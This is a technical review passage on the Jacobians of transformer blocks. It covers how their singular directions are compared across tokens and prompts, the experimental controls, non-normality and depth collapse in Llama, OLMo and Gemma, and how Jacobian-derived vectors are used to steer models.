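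To test whether one prompt's directions can be reused on another, we multiply R′ by the k right singular vectors from the first prompt, sum the squared lengths of the results, and divide by the energy in the top k directions of R′. This gives the share of the achievable energy that the first prompt's directions capture, which is 0.92 in the second row of the table and 0.08 in the third. The numerator requires only k JVPs. If we divide by the total energy of R′ instead, we can estimate the denominator with a few random probes and don't need an SVD for the new prompt.

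### Input and output directions

In the earlier example with the Jacobian uxᵀ, only the input direction changes with x, so Skifstad and colleagues' formula would give a score of 1 for any two nonzero inputs. Using the right singular vectors instead of the left ones compares the input directions, and the score then correctly falls to 0 for perpendicular inputs.

Wedin's theorem also doesn't show this difference, because it gives one bound for both sides. If x has length 1 and turns by 20 degrees, the bound is 32 degrees for each side, but the input direction actually rotates by 20 degrees and the output direction doesn't rotate. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) derives separate bounds for the left and right subspaces.

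The left and right singular vectors may behave differently in language models. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* translates the singular vectors of a whole network's detached Jacobians into tokens. In one example, the left vectors correspond to candidates for the next token, such as "most" and "one", and some of the right vectors correspond to variants of words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin". A single block's true Jacobian need not follow this pattern, but measuring only the left or only the right vectors could miss a difference between them.

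In the Jacobian for an earlier token's effect on a later one, the architecture treats the input and output sides differently. The branch Jacobian is (I + M)A, where A is now the attention derivative and M is the MLP derivative at the later position. If we fix the later token and vary the earlier one, every Jacobian in the set has the same factor I + M on its output side, so some agreement between output directions is built in. Aubry and colleagues run this comparison and the reverse, which fixes the earlier token and varies the later one. Results from the two comparisons should be averaged separately.

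### Choosing which inputs to compare

Tokens chosen at random from two prompts usually differ in identity, position, preceding text and topic at once. If their Jacobians differ, the comparison can't show which of these factors caused the difference. The plan below changes one factor at a time where possible.

| Factor | What to change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Token identity | the last token of a prompt | all the preceding text |
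| Prompt | the preceding passage | the last token, the length and the text domain |
| Position | the number of tokens before a fixed final sentence | the final sentence |
| Text domain | the source of the passage, such as code or law | the last token and the length |

Replacing the last token is the cleanest of these comparisons. Earlier positions can't attend to it, so all their vectors stay exactly the same.

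Position is the hardest factor to isolate. In a model with rotary position encoding, position affects attention scores only through the distance between tokens, so shifting a whole prompt by 100 positions changes nothing. In practice, a token at a later position can attend to more text. It is therefore useful to compare the effect of a longer prefix with that of a different prefix of the original length. If both reduce the overlap equally, length has no additional effect.

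The effect of text domain can be measured the same way. Two passages of code also differ from each other, so the effect of domain is the further drop in similarity between dominant directions when a passage from a legal document replaces one of the code passages. Ending both passages with the same common token, such as a comma or a digit, keeps the last token fixed across domains.

No published sample separates all four factors. Fernando and Guitchounts note that the rotary encoding cancels in their single-token inputs, so their Jacobians are the same at any position and cannot show its effect.

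Skifstad and colleagues draw 50 Jacobians per layer from prompts about one concept, such as clouds, and 50 from prompts on varied concepts. They take each Jacobian at the prompt's last token. If most prompts end in a full stop, many comparisons are between Jacobians taken at that same token, which could raise the similarity in both groups.

Ostrow and colleagues sampled more systematically, although they were studying spectra and averages rather than comparing pairs. They drew six prompts at random from each of 16 public datasets, including Wikipedia in six languages, Python code and poems, and took eight Jacobians from each prompt. This gives 2,688 pairs of Jacobians from the same prompt, 15,360 from different prompts in the same dataset and 276,480 from different datasets. Comparing the average similarity of pairs in these three groups would show how much prompt and domain matter, but token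 identity would still vary within every group.

The 294,528 pairs come from only 96 prompts, so they are far from independent, and confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts. Any estimate of a domain effect uses six prompts per dataset.

### Controls

Running a randomized SVD twice on the same Jacobian, with different random probes, gives the highest overlap that the method can detect. If two runs on one prompt overlap by 0.80 and runs on two different prompts overlap by 0.75, most of the 0.25 shortfall from 1 is estimation error.

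One control keeps the singular values of each Jacobian and replaces its singular vectors with random ones. Skifstad and colleagues use random orthogonal matrices, which have a flat spectrum, as their baseline. The spectrum changes the chance level of a weighted score. With m = 64 and d = 4,096, random directions score about 0.11 if all the singular values are equal, but about 0.01 if one of them dominates.

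A block uses the same weight matrices for every input, so its Jacobians can resemble each other even before training, as in the random ReLU MLP considered earlier. Running the same comparison on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the similarity comes from sharing weights rather than from training.

This control works only if both Jacobians come from the same block. Aubry and colleagues compare tokens across two fixed, randomly chosen layers and report no general coupling in untrained models. Two different untrained layers have independent weights, so their Jacobians would be unrelated even if each layer's Jacobian were the same for every token.

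Comparing J can make unrelated branches look alike, as the score of 0.998 shows, so a token's effect on itself should be compared through R, which excludes the skip connection.

The sample should exclude Jacobians taken at an attention sink, a position, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention whatever the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so if every prompt begins with the same start marker, the Jacobian at that position is identical on every prompt, which trivially raises the average similarity. The sink should stay in the prompt, because deleting it would change the attention of every later token. For effects between tokens, it is best to report pairs that start from the sink separately.

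In many models, a few coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the rest. If such a coordinate produces the same large singular direction on every prompt, it can account for nearly all of a weighted score, as in the second row of the table of scores. These coordinates can be removed from both sides of R by setting them to zero in every probe before the multiplication and in every result afterward. If the similarity then drops sharply, it came from those few coordinates rather than from the block's wider response.

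## Evidence from exact Jacobians of trained models

Fernando and Guitchounts computed about 170,000 exact block Jacobians from Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 7B. They used three versions of OLMo, saved before training, after 471,000 steps and after the final step, 1,413,814. They ran each of the five networks on 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using the lone-token method described earlier. Llama and OLMo each have 32 blocks and d = 4,096, and Gemma has 42 blocks and d = 2,560.

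The results are good evidence about how unevenly a trained block stretches its inputs and what happens when many blocks act in sequence. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of context because of how the researchers ran the blocks and averaged the matrices.

### Single blocks

The participation ratio of J ranged from 9 to 1,860 across blocks, so no single effective rank is typical of trained blocks. The highest value is nearly half the width of Llama or OLMo. A value of 9 is surprisingly low for a matrix that includes the identity as a term. If J were the identity except along one direction, it would have to stretch that direction by a factor of about 45 to give a participation ratio of 9 at d = 4,096.

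The condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, ranged from about 84 to 100,000. It was highest in the earliest and latest blocks because the smallest singular value collapses there. A high condition number therefore means that the block almost erases some direction, but it gives little information about how many directions dominate. For example, the branch R = −vvᵀ from the discussion of rank measures gives J an infinite condition number and a participation ratio of 4,095.

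Fernando and Guitchounts also computed eigenvalues and found that about 98% came in complex pairs, which they interpret as rotation that cannot be seen in the singular values. But a random real matrix of width 4,096 has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so almost 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too. The spread of the eigenvalues is more informative, since training changes it from tight clusters around 1 in every block of OLMo after the first to broad clouds in the complex plane.

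### The product of all blocks

In Llama, the product of all 32 Jacobians had an entropy rank of 6.7, computed on squared singular values. In OLMo it was about 326 before training and about 42 after, so the collapse came from training rather than from the architecture alone.

An appendix gives 55.5 for trained OLMo instead of 42, probably because of truncation. Both calculations keep only 512 singular values as they go, but the main one works backwards from the last block, while the appendix works forwards from the first. The order wouldn't matter without truncation, but with it each calculation discards different directions, including some that the remaining blocks might have amplified. Llama's figure changes less, from 6.7 to 7.1, presumably because so few directions account for most of its product.

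The rank measured before training, 326, is the least certain figure because truncation caps it at 512. In Everett's untrained networks, the rank levelled off above 20% of the width, which would be more than 800 here, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. The true rank before training may be well above 326, in which case training lowers the rank by more than the measured factor of eight.

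### Non-normality

A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Its singular values are then the magnitudes of its eigenvalues. For a non-normal matrix, the two can differ greatly. The matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) stretches the vector (0, 1) to (10, 1), even though both of its eigenvalues are 1. Its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1.

Fernando and Guitchounts measure non-normality by self-alignment, the subspace overlap between a block's top 64 input directions and its own top 64 output directions. Self-alignment is 1 for a normal matrix, and the chance level is 0.016 in Llama and OLMo and 0.025 in Gemma. The table shows average self-alignment for J over the early, middle and late blocks.

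| Network | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.635 | 0.951 | 0.979 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.428 | 0.653 | 0.859 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.073 | 0.299 | 0.556 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.061 | 0.660 |

Gemma's early blocks score well below chance, with one at 0.0003. The input directions that such a block responds to most strongly are almost perpendicular to the output directions it writes to most strongly.

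In all three trained models, self-alignment rises with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts describe a gradient from rotating early blocks to nearly symmetric late ones, but the size of the branch could account for part of it. A weak branch makes the block Jacobian J = I + R look almost symmetric, no matter how non-normal the branch Jacobian R is. For example, let R = s·uvᵀ, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. The input and output directions of R are perpendicular whatever the value of s, but the squared cosine between the top input and output directions of J is 4/(4 + s²), which is 0.04 for s = 10 and 0.998 for s = 0.1.

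In Llama, the branch shrinks relative to J with depth, so self-alignment would rise somewhat even if R kept the same structure. Untrained OLMo fits this explanation. Self-alignment is at chance in its first block, but its blocks become nearly symmetric by layer 5 even though all the weights are random. Computing self-alignment for R rather than J avoids this effect.

### Removing the non-normal part

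To find out whether non-normality causes the collapse over depth, Fernando and Guitchounts used the Schur decomposition,

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*

Here Q is a unitary matrix (the complex version of a rotation), Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and N has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. J is normal exactly when N is zero. The experiment multiplied N by a factor c in every block, leaving the eigenvalues unchanged, and recomputed the product. Two controls, run on Llama and OLMo, each used four random draws. The table gives the entropy rank of the product.

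| Version of the blocks | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B, trained | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| as trained (c = 1) | 7.1 | 55.5 | 5.9 |
| N removed (c = 0) | 45.4 | 314 | 39.3 |
| N doubled (c = 2) | 2.5 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| N replaced by random entries of the same total energy | 216 | 349 | – |
| Q replaced by a random unitary matrix | 16.5 | 305 | – |

Replacing N with random entries raises the rank far above its trained value. The amount of energy in N therefore doesn't explain the collapse, so the arrangement of that energy must matter. However, the random matrix fills all the entries, which also changes the eigenvalues, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of N.

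Randomising Q, a unitary change of basis, preserves every block's singular values and alters only how the directions of one block relate to those of the next. Llama's rank then rises only from 7.1 to 16.5, so most of its collapse would occur even if the blocks were randomly oriented, because each block stretches some directions much more than others. In OLMo the rank rises to 305, close to the untrained value, so the collapse there depends on how the blocks are aligned with each other.

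Setting N to zero is harder to interpret, because it also evens out the singular values. In the example with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1), replacing the 10 with 0 leaves the identity, whose singular values are both 1. The rise from 7.1 to 45.4 in Llama therefore reflects changes in both the directions and each block's spectrum. Even 45.4 is only about 1% of Llama's width, so much of the collapse remains without N. OLMo comes much closer to its untrained rank with N set to zero.

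Fernando and Guitchounts repeated the experiment on R, found similar results and concluded that the skip connection was not responsible. But the results could hardly have differed, because subtracting the identity from J changes only the eigenvalues, giving R = Q(Λ − I + N)Q*. Scaling N in R and adding the identity back gives Q(Λ + cN)Q*, the same matrix as scaling N in J.

The two versions can differ only through rounding or because the Schur decomposition is not unique. Listing the eigenvalues in a different order gives a different Q and N. In Llama, removing N multiplied the rank by 6.4 in the J version and 7.7 in the R version, which gives some idea of how much these incidental choices matter.

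### Alignment between neighbouring blocks

If one block's output lies along the directions that the next block stretches most, their stretches multiply. *MSign* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm for language models, proves a simple version of this. The largest singular value of a product AB is at least the product of the largest singular values of A and B, multiplied by the cosine between B's top output direction and A's top input direction. When the cosine is near zero, this lower bound is uninformative, but the largest singular value of AB can still be large because of other directions.

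Fernando and Guitchounts measured the overlap between each block's top 64 output directions and the next block's top 64 input directions. For J in Llama, the overlap averaged 0.016, which is the chance level, and rose to 0.068 at the end of the network. Using R raised the average only to 0.019. Trained OLMo was the exception. Its overlap for R was exactly at chance before training, but averaged 0.060 afterward, with values of 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14.

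This seems to contradict Aubry and colleagues' finding that the leading singular vectors of different blocks' branch Jacobians align in trained models. On a prompt asking for the capital of France, for example, one block's singular vectors nearly diagonalised the Jacobians of others between blocks 9 and 16. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, whose training checkpoints are public, this coupling grew throughout training and became strongest between neighbouring blocks. Across models, average coupling correlated with benchmark scores (R² = 0.8).

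Aubry and colleagues compare the output directions of one block with those of another, and inputs with inputs, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts compare the outputs of one block with the inputs of the next. If every block has the same branch R = uvᵀ, with u perpendicular to v, the coupling is perfect but the overlap from output to input is zero, because each branch maps the previous branch's output to zero. The product of 32 such blocks is I + 32uvᵀ, so their effects only add up. If every branch were uuᵀ instead, both scores would be 1 and the product would stretch u by a factor of 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

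Aubry and colleagues assume something like the second case in a theoretical discussion, where they explain the exponential growth of representations with depth by taking the left and right singular vectors to coincide. They define a matrix that could test this assumption, V′ᵀRU′, but report no results for it. The near-chance overlap in Llama counts against the assumption, but not against the measured coupling.

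The comparison is still loose. Aubry and colleagues used individual Jacobians and whole prompts, and they quantised some of the larger models (stored the weights at reduced precision) to fit the computation into memory. Fernando and Guitchounts did not use full prompts or, for this measure, individual Jacobians.

### What a lone token leaves out

When a token is run alone, the attention scores contribute nothing to the Jacobian, but they do contribute in ordinary use. *Chaos in reason* reports the entropy of the attention weights in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, as a share of the maximum for the number of visible tokens. The share fluctuated between 0.4 and 0.8 across heads and layers. The scores' contribution would vanish only at a share of 0, although the entropy doesn't determine how large the contribution is.

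By contrast, running a token alone exaggerates its contribution through a head's value path, by a factor of 20 if the token gives itself 5% of that head's attention in the real prompt.

The MLP's derivative may also be wrong. The MLP receives h + Attn(h), and removing the other tokens changes Attn(h), so the calculation differentiates the MLP at a vector the model never produced on that passage, where different hidden units may be active. The error carries over into the product of all the blocks' Jacobians. An isolated block's output differs from the vector recorded before the next block, so the product is not the derivative of any actual run of the model.

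With the correct Jacobians, such a product would give a token's effect on itself exactly. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a change in a token cannot pass to a later position and come back.

The 1,000 Jacobians for a block depend on the passage only through the last token's vector. If two prompts gave that token the same vector, their Jacobians in this study would be identical, even if their other tokens were very different. The method omits the other tokens' direct influence within the block. Running the block on the whole prompt and differentiating only with respect to the last token would include this influence. That would take the same number of vector products, but each would require more computation.

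### Measurements with the prompt in place

*Chaos in reason* reports exact Jacobians for the MLP, computed from activations in full prompts. Their largest singular value exceeded 1 in every layer. Their average squared stretch exceeded 1 in all but the first few layers and rose towards the end of the network. These values exclude the preceding normalisation, which rescales them within the block. A replication on Phi-4-mini-instruct (3.8 billion parameters) gave qualitatively identical results.

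The average squared stretch closely followed a simple formula:

average squared stretch ≈ F_down (F_gate·D + F_up·S)

Each F is a scaled measure of the size of a weight matrix and is the same for every input. S is the mean squared value of the gates, φ(g), across hidden units. D is the mean squared value of φ′(g)·a, the factor that multiplies each unit's gate direction in the derivative. Context therefore changes the overall size of the MLP's Jacobian mainly through S and D. The fit was worst in the second and third layers, where a few outlier tokens inflated the measured average. The formula doesn't describe directions, so it can't be used to determine whether the Jacobians at two inputs with similar S and D also share their dominant singular vectors.

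The same paper tests the linear approximation on the running model. For small changes to one token's embedding, the size of the resulting change in the middle layers grew as the size of the embedding change to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. An exactly linear response would give a power of 1. For the very smallest changes, 16-bit rounding error hid the response.

Vo and Tong (2025), in *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers*, also kept the preceding text in a smaller study of GPT-2. They split the works of Shakespeare into sentences of at most 100 tokens and differentiated attention and the MLP separately at the last token, without the skip connection. Over 600 samples, the largest singular value was typically between 15 and 45 in layers 2 to 10 and higher in the first and last layers. They call this quantity the spectral radius, which normally refers to eigenvalues, but their formula uses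 singular values, so the measurement is sound as a largest singular value.

Vo and Tong's other conclusion, that attention concentrates its energy in fewer directions than the MLP, does not hold up. They base it on the ratio of the second singular value to the first, which is higher for attention. A higher ratio means that the top two singular values are closer together, so if anything the result points the other way. Two singular values are also too few to establish how concentrated a spectrum of 768 is.

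### What the mean leaves out

Fernando and Guitchounts computed the eigenvalues, self-alignment and Schur decompositions from the mean of each block's 1,000 Jacobians. They almost certainly used these means for the products over depth too. Their Schur experiment explicitly starts from the mean Jacobians, and its unmodified product has an entropy rank of 7.1 in Llama. The paper does not specify whether the main calculation uses individual or mean Jacobians, but it reports one result per network, and the entropy rank of 6.7 for Llama is close to the 7.1 from the Schur experiment.

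A product of mean Jacobians, like a single mean matrix, can have a higher or lower rank than the corresponding products for individual prompts, so the figure of 6.7 could be too high or too low for a typical passage. Ostrow and colleagues show in four language models that the singular values of a mean Jacobian can differ considerably from those of the individual Jacobians it averages.

The choice of passages also limits the variation. Fernando and Guitchounts took them in dataset order, so neighbouring samples may come from the same article. Wikipedia paragraphs usually end in a full stop, so many of the 1,000 last tokens are probably the same token or one of a few.

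The study doesn't use any of its measures of direction to compare passages, although it could do so with the same matrices. A simple first comparison would be to divide the squared size of the mean R by the average squared size of the individual Rs. The ratio would be close to 1 if the block's local map hardly changed between passages, and about 0.001 if the 1,000 matrices were unrelated.

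## Evidence from comparing and reusing Jacobians across inputs

Aubry and colleagues compared the leading directions of block Jacobians across tokens within a prompt and found strong alignment between different tokens' effects on themselves. Skifstad and colleagues compared leading directions across prompts and found moderate to strong alignment. Other researchers reused a Jacobian from one input on others, usually to steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by adding vectors to its residual stream. Much of this steering worked, but it is weaker evidence of a stable local map than it seems, because a vector can steer a model well even if the Jacobian used to derive it is inaccurate at the new input.

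### Similar derivatives, linear fit and useful steering

"Local linearity" can refer to any of three properties, each of which can hold without the others: a block has similar derivatives at different inputs, one linear map predicts the block's output over a sizeable distance, or a direction computed at one input steers the model at another.

Similar derivatives at a sample of inputs do not guarantee accurate linear predictions between them. The function x + sin(2πx)/(2π) has a derivative of exactly 2 at every whole number, so the linear prediction from x = 0 to x = 1 is a rise of 2, but the true rise is 1. Conversely, a function can stay close to a straight line even when its derivative varies widely. For example, x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of the line y = x, although its derivative ranges from −9 to 11.

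An identity from calculus connects the two properties. Let b(x) be the vector that a block adds to the stream at input x, and hold the other tokens fixed. Then

b(y) − b(x) = R̄(y − x)

where R̄ is the average of the branch Jacobian along the straight line from x to y. The Jacobian at x predicts the change well if R(x) and R̄ act almost alike on the single vector y − x. Comparing R(x) with R(y) covers every direction, but only at the two ends of the line. It is easy to test the prediction directly: one JVP gives R(x)(y − x), and two ordinary runs of the block give the true change.

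Steering needs less accuracy than prediction. A step at 60 degrees to the best direction still has half the first-order effect of an equally long step along it. But accuracy alone isn't enough, because even a perfectly linear block might respond most strongly to a direction that only affects punctuation.

### Tokens within one prompt

Aubry and colleagues studied more than 30 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Falcon, Pythia and GPT-2, and left out the skip connection. They computed the coupling between pairs of Jacobians, each describing a different token's effect on itself. In trained models, the coupling matrices had a strong diagonal and small entries elsewhere, as they would if the two Jacobians shared their leading directions. Untrained models did not show this pattern.

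The evidence for alignment between tokens consists of plots, with no average score. The plots show absolute values, so two Jacobians that respond in opposite directions would look as well aligned as two that agree. All the tokens in a comparison also come from the same prompt, so the plots don't show whether the alignment holds when the topic or language changes.

If the two Jacobians come from different layers, alignment between them can't come from reusing the same matrices, because each layer has its own weights. It more likely comes from something that training establishes throughout the residual stream. One candidate is the stream's few very large coordinates, which could produce the same leading direction at every token and in every layer.

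For the effect of one token on another, Aubry and colleagues found clear alignment for some token pairs and weak alignment for others, whether they fixed the earlier token or the later one. A possible reason comes from the attention formulas, in which the value path weights each head's fixed matrix by that head's attention to the earlier token. Two token pairs will therefore have similar value paths if they depend on the same heads, but may not if they depend on different ones. A token's effect on itself also includes the MLP's direct response to the token, which doesn't depend on any head's attention to another position.

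To calculate the correlation with benchmark scores (R² = 0.80), Aubry and colleagues compared the Jacobians of different layers at the last token of each prompt and averaged over pairs of layers. This measure does not compare Jacobians across contexts, so a model could score highly even if its Jacobians changed completely from one prompt to the next, as long as they changed together in every layer.

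Model width may also contribute to the correlation, because wider models tend to do better on benchmarks and their coupling scores may be higher even for unrelated Jacobians. The calculation used the top tenth of the singular directions, which is 76 in the smallest GPT-2 and 819 in a model with d = 8,192. If the singular values were all equal, unrelated Jacobians would score about 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.97 in the larger one under the usual normalisation. Aubry and colleagues report that coupling predicts benchmark scores better than width does, and that the relationship persists for other percentages of the directions. But any fixed percentage means more directions in a wider model, so recomputing the correlation with the version of the score that is 0 for unrelated matrices would be a better check.

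In one experiment, they also added "Let's think step by step" to school mathematics problems. The coupling of each layer with the others changed only slightly, rising throughout the Llama models, falling in Phi-2 and moving in both directions in the Gemma models. So the alignment between layers persists under at least this small change of context, which also replaces the last token.

### Different prompts

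Skifstad and colleagues compared prompts within a single layer, which bears more directly on how Jacobians vary with context. They computed 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and measured the similarity of all 1,225 pairs. For prompts on unrelated concepts, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in between. For prompts about clouds, similarity varied less across layers and was about 0.5 in the middle layers.

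An appendix repeats the comparison on Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B. It describes the results as consistent with those for Gemma but shows only heat maps, without numerical averages. Further heat maps cover code and law prompts, including some for Qwen2.5-32B. Others cover sets of prompts that mix code with Japanese text in three models, and code with adversarial prompts in Gemma. Alignment was weaker between different kinds of text than within each kind, but it did not disappear.

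Domain therefore seems to matter, but these comparisons don't isolate its effect. Every Jacobian was taken at the last token, and code and Japanese prompts usually end in different tokens. The lower similarity between domains could come from the last token, the preceding text, or both.

Across prompts about a single topic, such as dogs, the normalised singular value spectra almost coincided, each with a sharp peak at the top. This suggests that effective rank is stable within a topic, but singular values alone cannot show whether the peak corresponds to the same directions for each prompt.

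### What a similarity of 0.8 could mean

The score weights each output direction by its singular value, so very different pairs of Jacobians can get the same score. Suppose two Jacobians each have one singular value of 10 and 25 singular values of 1 among the directions compared. If they share only the top output direction and the others are perpendicular, the score is 100/125, or 0.8. If every output direction turns by 37 degrees, the score is also 0.8. The unweighted subspace overlap is 0.04 in the first case and 0.64 in the second.

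The sharp peak in the measured spectra makes the first explanation plausible, and the learned gains on Gemma 2's normalised outputs could also support it. If a few of these gains are much larger than the rest, the leading output directions will lean towards the same coordinates on every prompt. But Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 have no such output gains and still showed alignment, so the gains can't be the whole explanation.

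A more serious limitation is that Skifstad and colleagues compared only output directions. For the earlier function ½‖x‖²u, whose Jacobians always score 1, the linear prediction for a move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is −u, but the true change is zero. A trained MLP is less extreme, but its output directions may still be more stable than its input directions because its hidden units write along fixed directions.

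Their Jacobians include the skip connection, and its effect on the score depends on m, the number of directions compared. Gemma-2-2B has d = 2,304. If m = 64 and the branches are unrelated, the skip connection gives a score of at most about 0.14, far below 0.8. If m is half of d, two unrelated subspaces score about 0.64 when the singular values are equal. The description of the experiment does not give m, but if the researchers followed their own advice to keep it far below d, the skip connection is unlikely to explain much of the result.

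The random baseline has a flat spectrum, which raises its score at small m, so Jacobians that score above it are more similar than chance alone would produce. The baseline doesn't measure how much of the similarity comes from training rather than from shared weights. Repeating the comparison on an untrained copy of Gemma would separate the two. Aubry and colleagues tested untrained models, but their results can't be used for this because they compared different layers.

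There is good evidence that prompts share some strong output directions within a layer. It is not yet clear how many they share, or whether the block is sensitive to the same input changes on each prompt.

### One linearisation applied to another prompt

Skifstad and colleagues also tested whether a Jacobian from one prompt can help control the model on another. They recorded a residual vector z̄ₖ at each layer k for one prompt and computed the block Jacobian Jₖ at each vector. They then ran a second prompt and tried to move its last token's vectors to match the recorded ones.

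At each layer the controller measures the deviation δₖ between the two vectors and adds the correction −Kₖδₖ. The matrix Kₖ comes from the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method that balances the size of the remaining deviations against the size of the corrections. It uses only the Jacobians from the first prompt. The deviation at the next layer is

δₖ₊₁ = (Jₖ − Kₖ)δₖ + rₖ

where rₖ is the error of the linear approximation. (If the recorded sequence is an average over prompts, another error term appears, because the model would not produce that sequence by itself.)

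Their theorem assumes that ‖rₖ‖ is at most ½Lₖ‖δₖ‖², so halving the deviation cuts the largest possible error to a quarter. The bound on the deviation adds up the errors from all earlier layers, after the later matrices J − K have stretched or shrunk them. To estimate Lₖ, the researchers measured 2‖rₖ‖/‖δₖ‖² over a sample of runs and took the largest value. In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the deviations stayed below the resulting bound at every layer.

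This is weaker support for local linearity than it sounds. For any run that helped set Lₖ, the measured error automatically satisfies the theorem's assumption, and the bound then follows by algebra. New runs can violate the bound, but only if their errors are larger than those in the sample. Lₖ can also be large, so a valid bound doesn't imply a small error.

Feedback also compensates for errors in the Jacobian, so tracking can be accurate even when the Jacobian predicts poorly. Suppose a deviation in one dimension grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer, but the controller assumes a factor of 1 and subtracts the whole deviation each time. A fifth of the deviation remains after each layer, and only 0.03% after five. Without feedback, the same model would predict no growth over five layers, when the true deviation grows by a factor of about 2.5. Repeating the experiment with every Jₖ replaced by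 the identity would show how much the tracking depends on the Jacobians.

The skip connection also makes the errors look small. Suppose the deviation has length 10 and changes the branch's output by a vector of length 2 at right angles to it. A model that ignores the branch has an error of 2 in a total change of 10.2, or about 20%, but its error in predicting the change in the branch's output is 100%. Skifstad and colleagues divide their tracking errors by the typical size of the activations, which is a meaningful scale for control but does not test how well R fits.

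The theorem also assumes that the block is one fixed function of the last token's vector. If the second prompt's earlier tokens stay in place, attention computes a different function from the one whose Jacobian the researchers took. Part of rₖ then comes from the change of context and would remain even if the two last-token vectors were identical. Separating this part from the part caused by the function's curvature would directly measure how much the earlier text matters.

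Skifstad and colleagues tested the controller on unusual inputs with Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B. In one test, the controller used Jacobians from a code prompt to steer a run that began with Japanese text. In another, the inputs were adversarial prompts. The linear approximation became less accurate and the bound looser, but the tracking remained stable.

### A frozen Jacobian within one prompt

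Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, reuse a Jacobian over a shorter range, along the path of a single steered activation. They aim to change one grammatical feature of the next word, such as its tense, while disturbing the model's other predictions as little as possible. For a small change δ at some layer, the disturbance is approximately

½δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

Here J is the Jacobian from that layer to the last one, and H describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to changes in the final vector. The disturbance is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

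For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues estimated the 50 leading directions of G at the start and kept the Jacobian in G frozen for the rest of the method's 30 steps, updating only H. Recomputing the Jacobian at every step took about 30 times as much computation and gave less accurate results. They attribute the lower accuracy to noise in the repeated estimates, which outweighed the benefit of an up-to-date Jacobian.

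The finding is useful for anyone building such a system, but it does not show that the Jacobian stayed the same. It compares one noisy estimate with a series of noisy estimates, and Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the comparison. The Jacobian is also not completely frozen, because each step recomputes the product Jᵀβ at the current activation, where β is the direction of the grammatical feature in the final layer. This keeps the most relevant part of the Jacobian current. On GPT-2 Small, the method computes exact Jacobians at every step, and freezing those would remove the estimation noise from the comparison. The result would still apply only to one prompt and a path that starts at that prompt's activation.

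Their theory explains why steering tolerates errors in the Jacobian. If a steering vector achieves the required change in the feature but differs from the best one by a vector e, the extra disturbance is ½eᵀGe. An error of length 1 adds 50 along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue 100, and 0.005 along one with eigenvalue 0.01. Most of G's eigenvalues are small. In GPT-2 Small, the median entropy rank of G, computed from its eigenvalues, was between 18 and 131 out of 768, depending on the layer. In the two larger models it was between 3 and 6, although this was computed from only the 50 directions kept. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the cosine between a steering vector and the best one is a poor measure of how well the steering vector will work.

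An ablation suggests that steering needs little of the Jacobian. It replaced G with the identity and kept only the vector Jᵀβ, which takes a single VJP to compute. The disturbance to other predictions rose by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it rose by factors of 1.79 and 2.45. These figures cover only cases where both versions reached the target, and in Qwen3-8B the simpler version reached far fewer targets (23% to 36%, compared with 68% to 75%). The full matrix therefore helps, but steering still works with almost all of it removed, so it is not a sensitive test of whether the matrix is right.

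Wang and colleagues also examined how far the steering direction remains useful, in a synthetic model small enough to compute the best direction exactly. They can guarantee that their formula for the disturbance is accurate only within a certain distance, and the median steps were between 82 and 1,183 times that distance. The median cosine between their direction and the best one was still at least 0.997. The guarantee is a worst case, so the formula may hold at longer distances. Still, the result supports treating the accuracy of a direction separately from that of a predicted amount.

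### Steering vectors from one prompt

*Power Steering*, a 2026 blog post, takes the Jacobian from a source layer to a later target layer and uses its singular vectors as steering vectors, choosing the input directions to which the target layer responds most strongly. Block power iteration converged in about five rounds, each equivalent to about three passes through the model, so one pair of layers takes about 15 passes if a batch of vectors counts as a single pass. Counting each product separately, as earlier, finding 12 vectors in five rounds takes about 120 products.

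The matrix differs from the token-pair Jacobians considered so far because the post's example code adds the same vector at every position in the source layer and measures the response at every position in the target layer. A top singular vector therefore reflects the combined effect across all the tokens in the prompt, so it may transfer to other prompts more easily than the top direction of a single token's Jacobian.

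One experiment in the post used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The source prompt asked for the product of two sums in the form "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?". Without steering, the model usually copied the pattern of the earlier examples in its prompt and guessed. 378 pairs of layers were searched for vectors that made the model work through the steps, and two of these vectors were then tried on other tasks.

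| Task | Accuracy without steering | Vector from layers 7 to 25 | Vector from layers 9 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same form as the source prompt | 8% | 80% | 83% |
| Sums of two-digit numbers | 0% | 71% | 69% |
| Three variables instead of two | 6% | 85% | 90% |
| Several operations in a row | 11% | 84% | 90% |
| Word problems, easy | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Word problems, hard | 79% | 68% | 54% |

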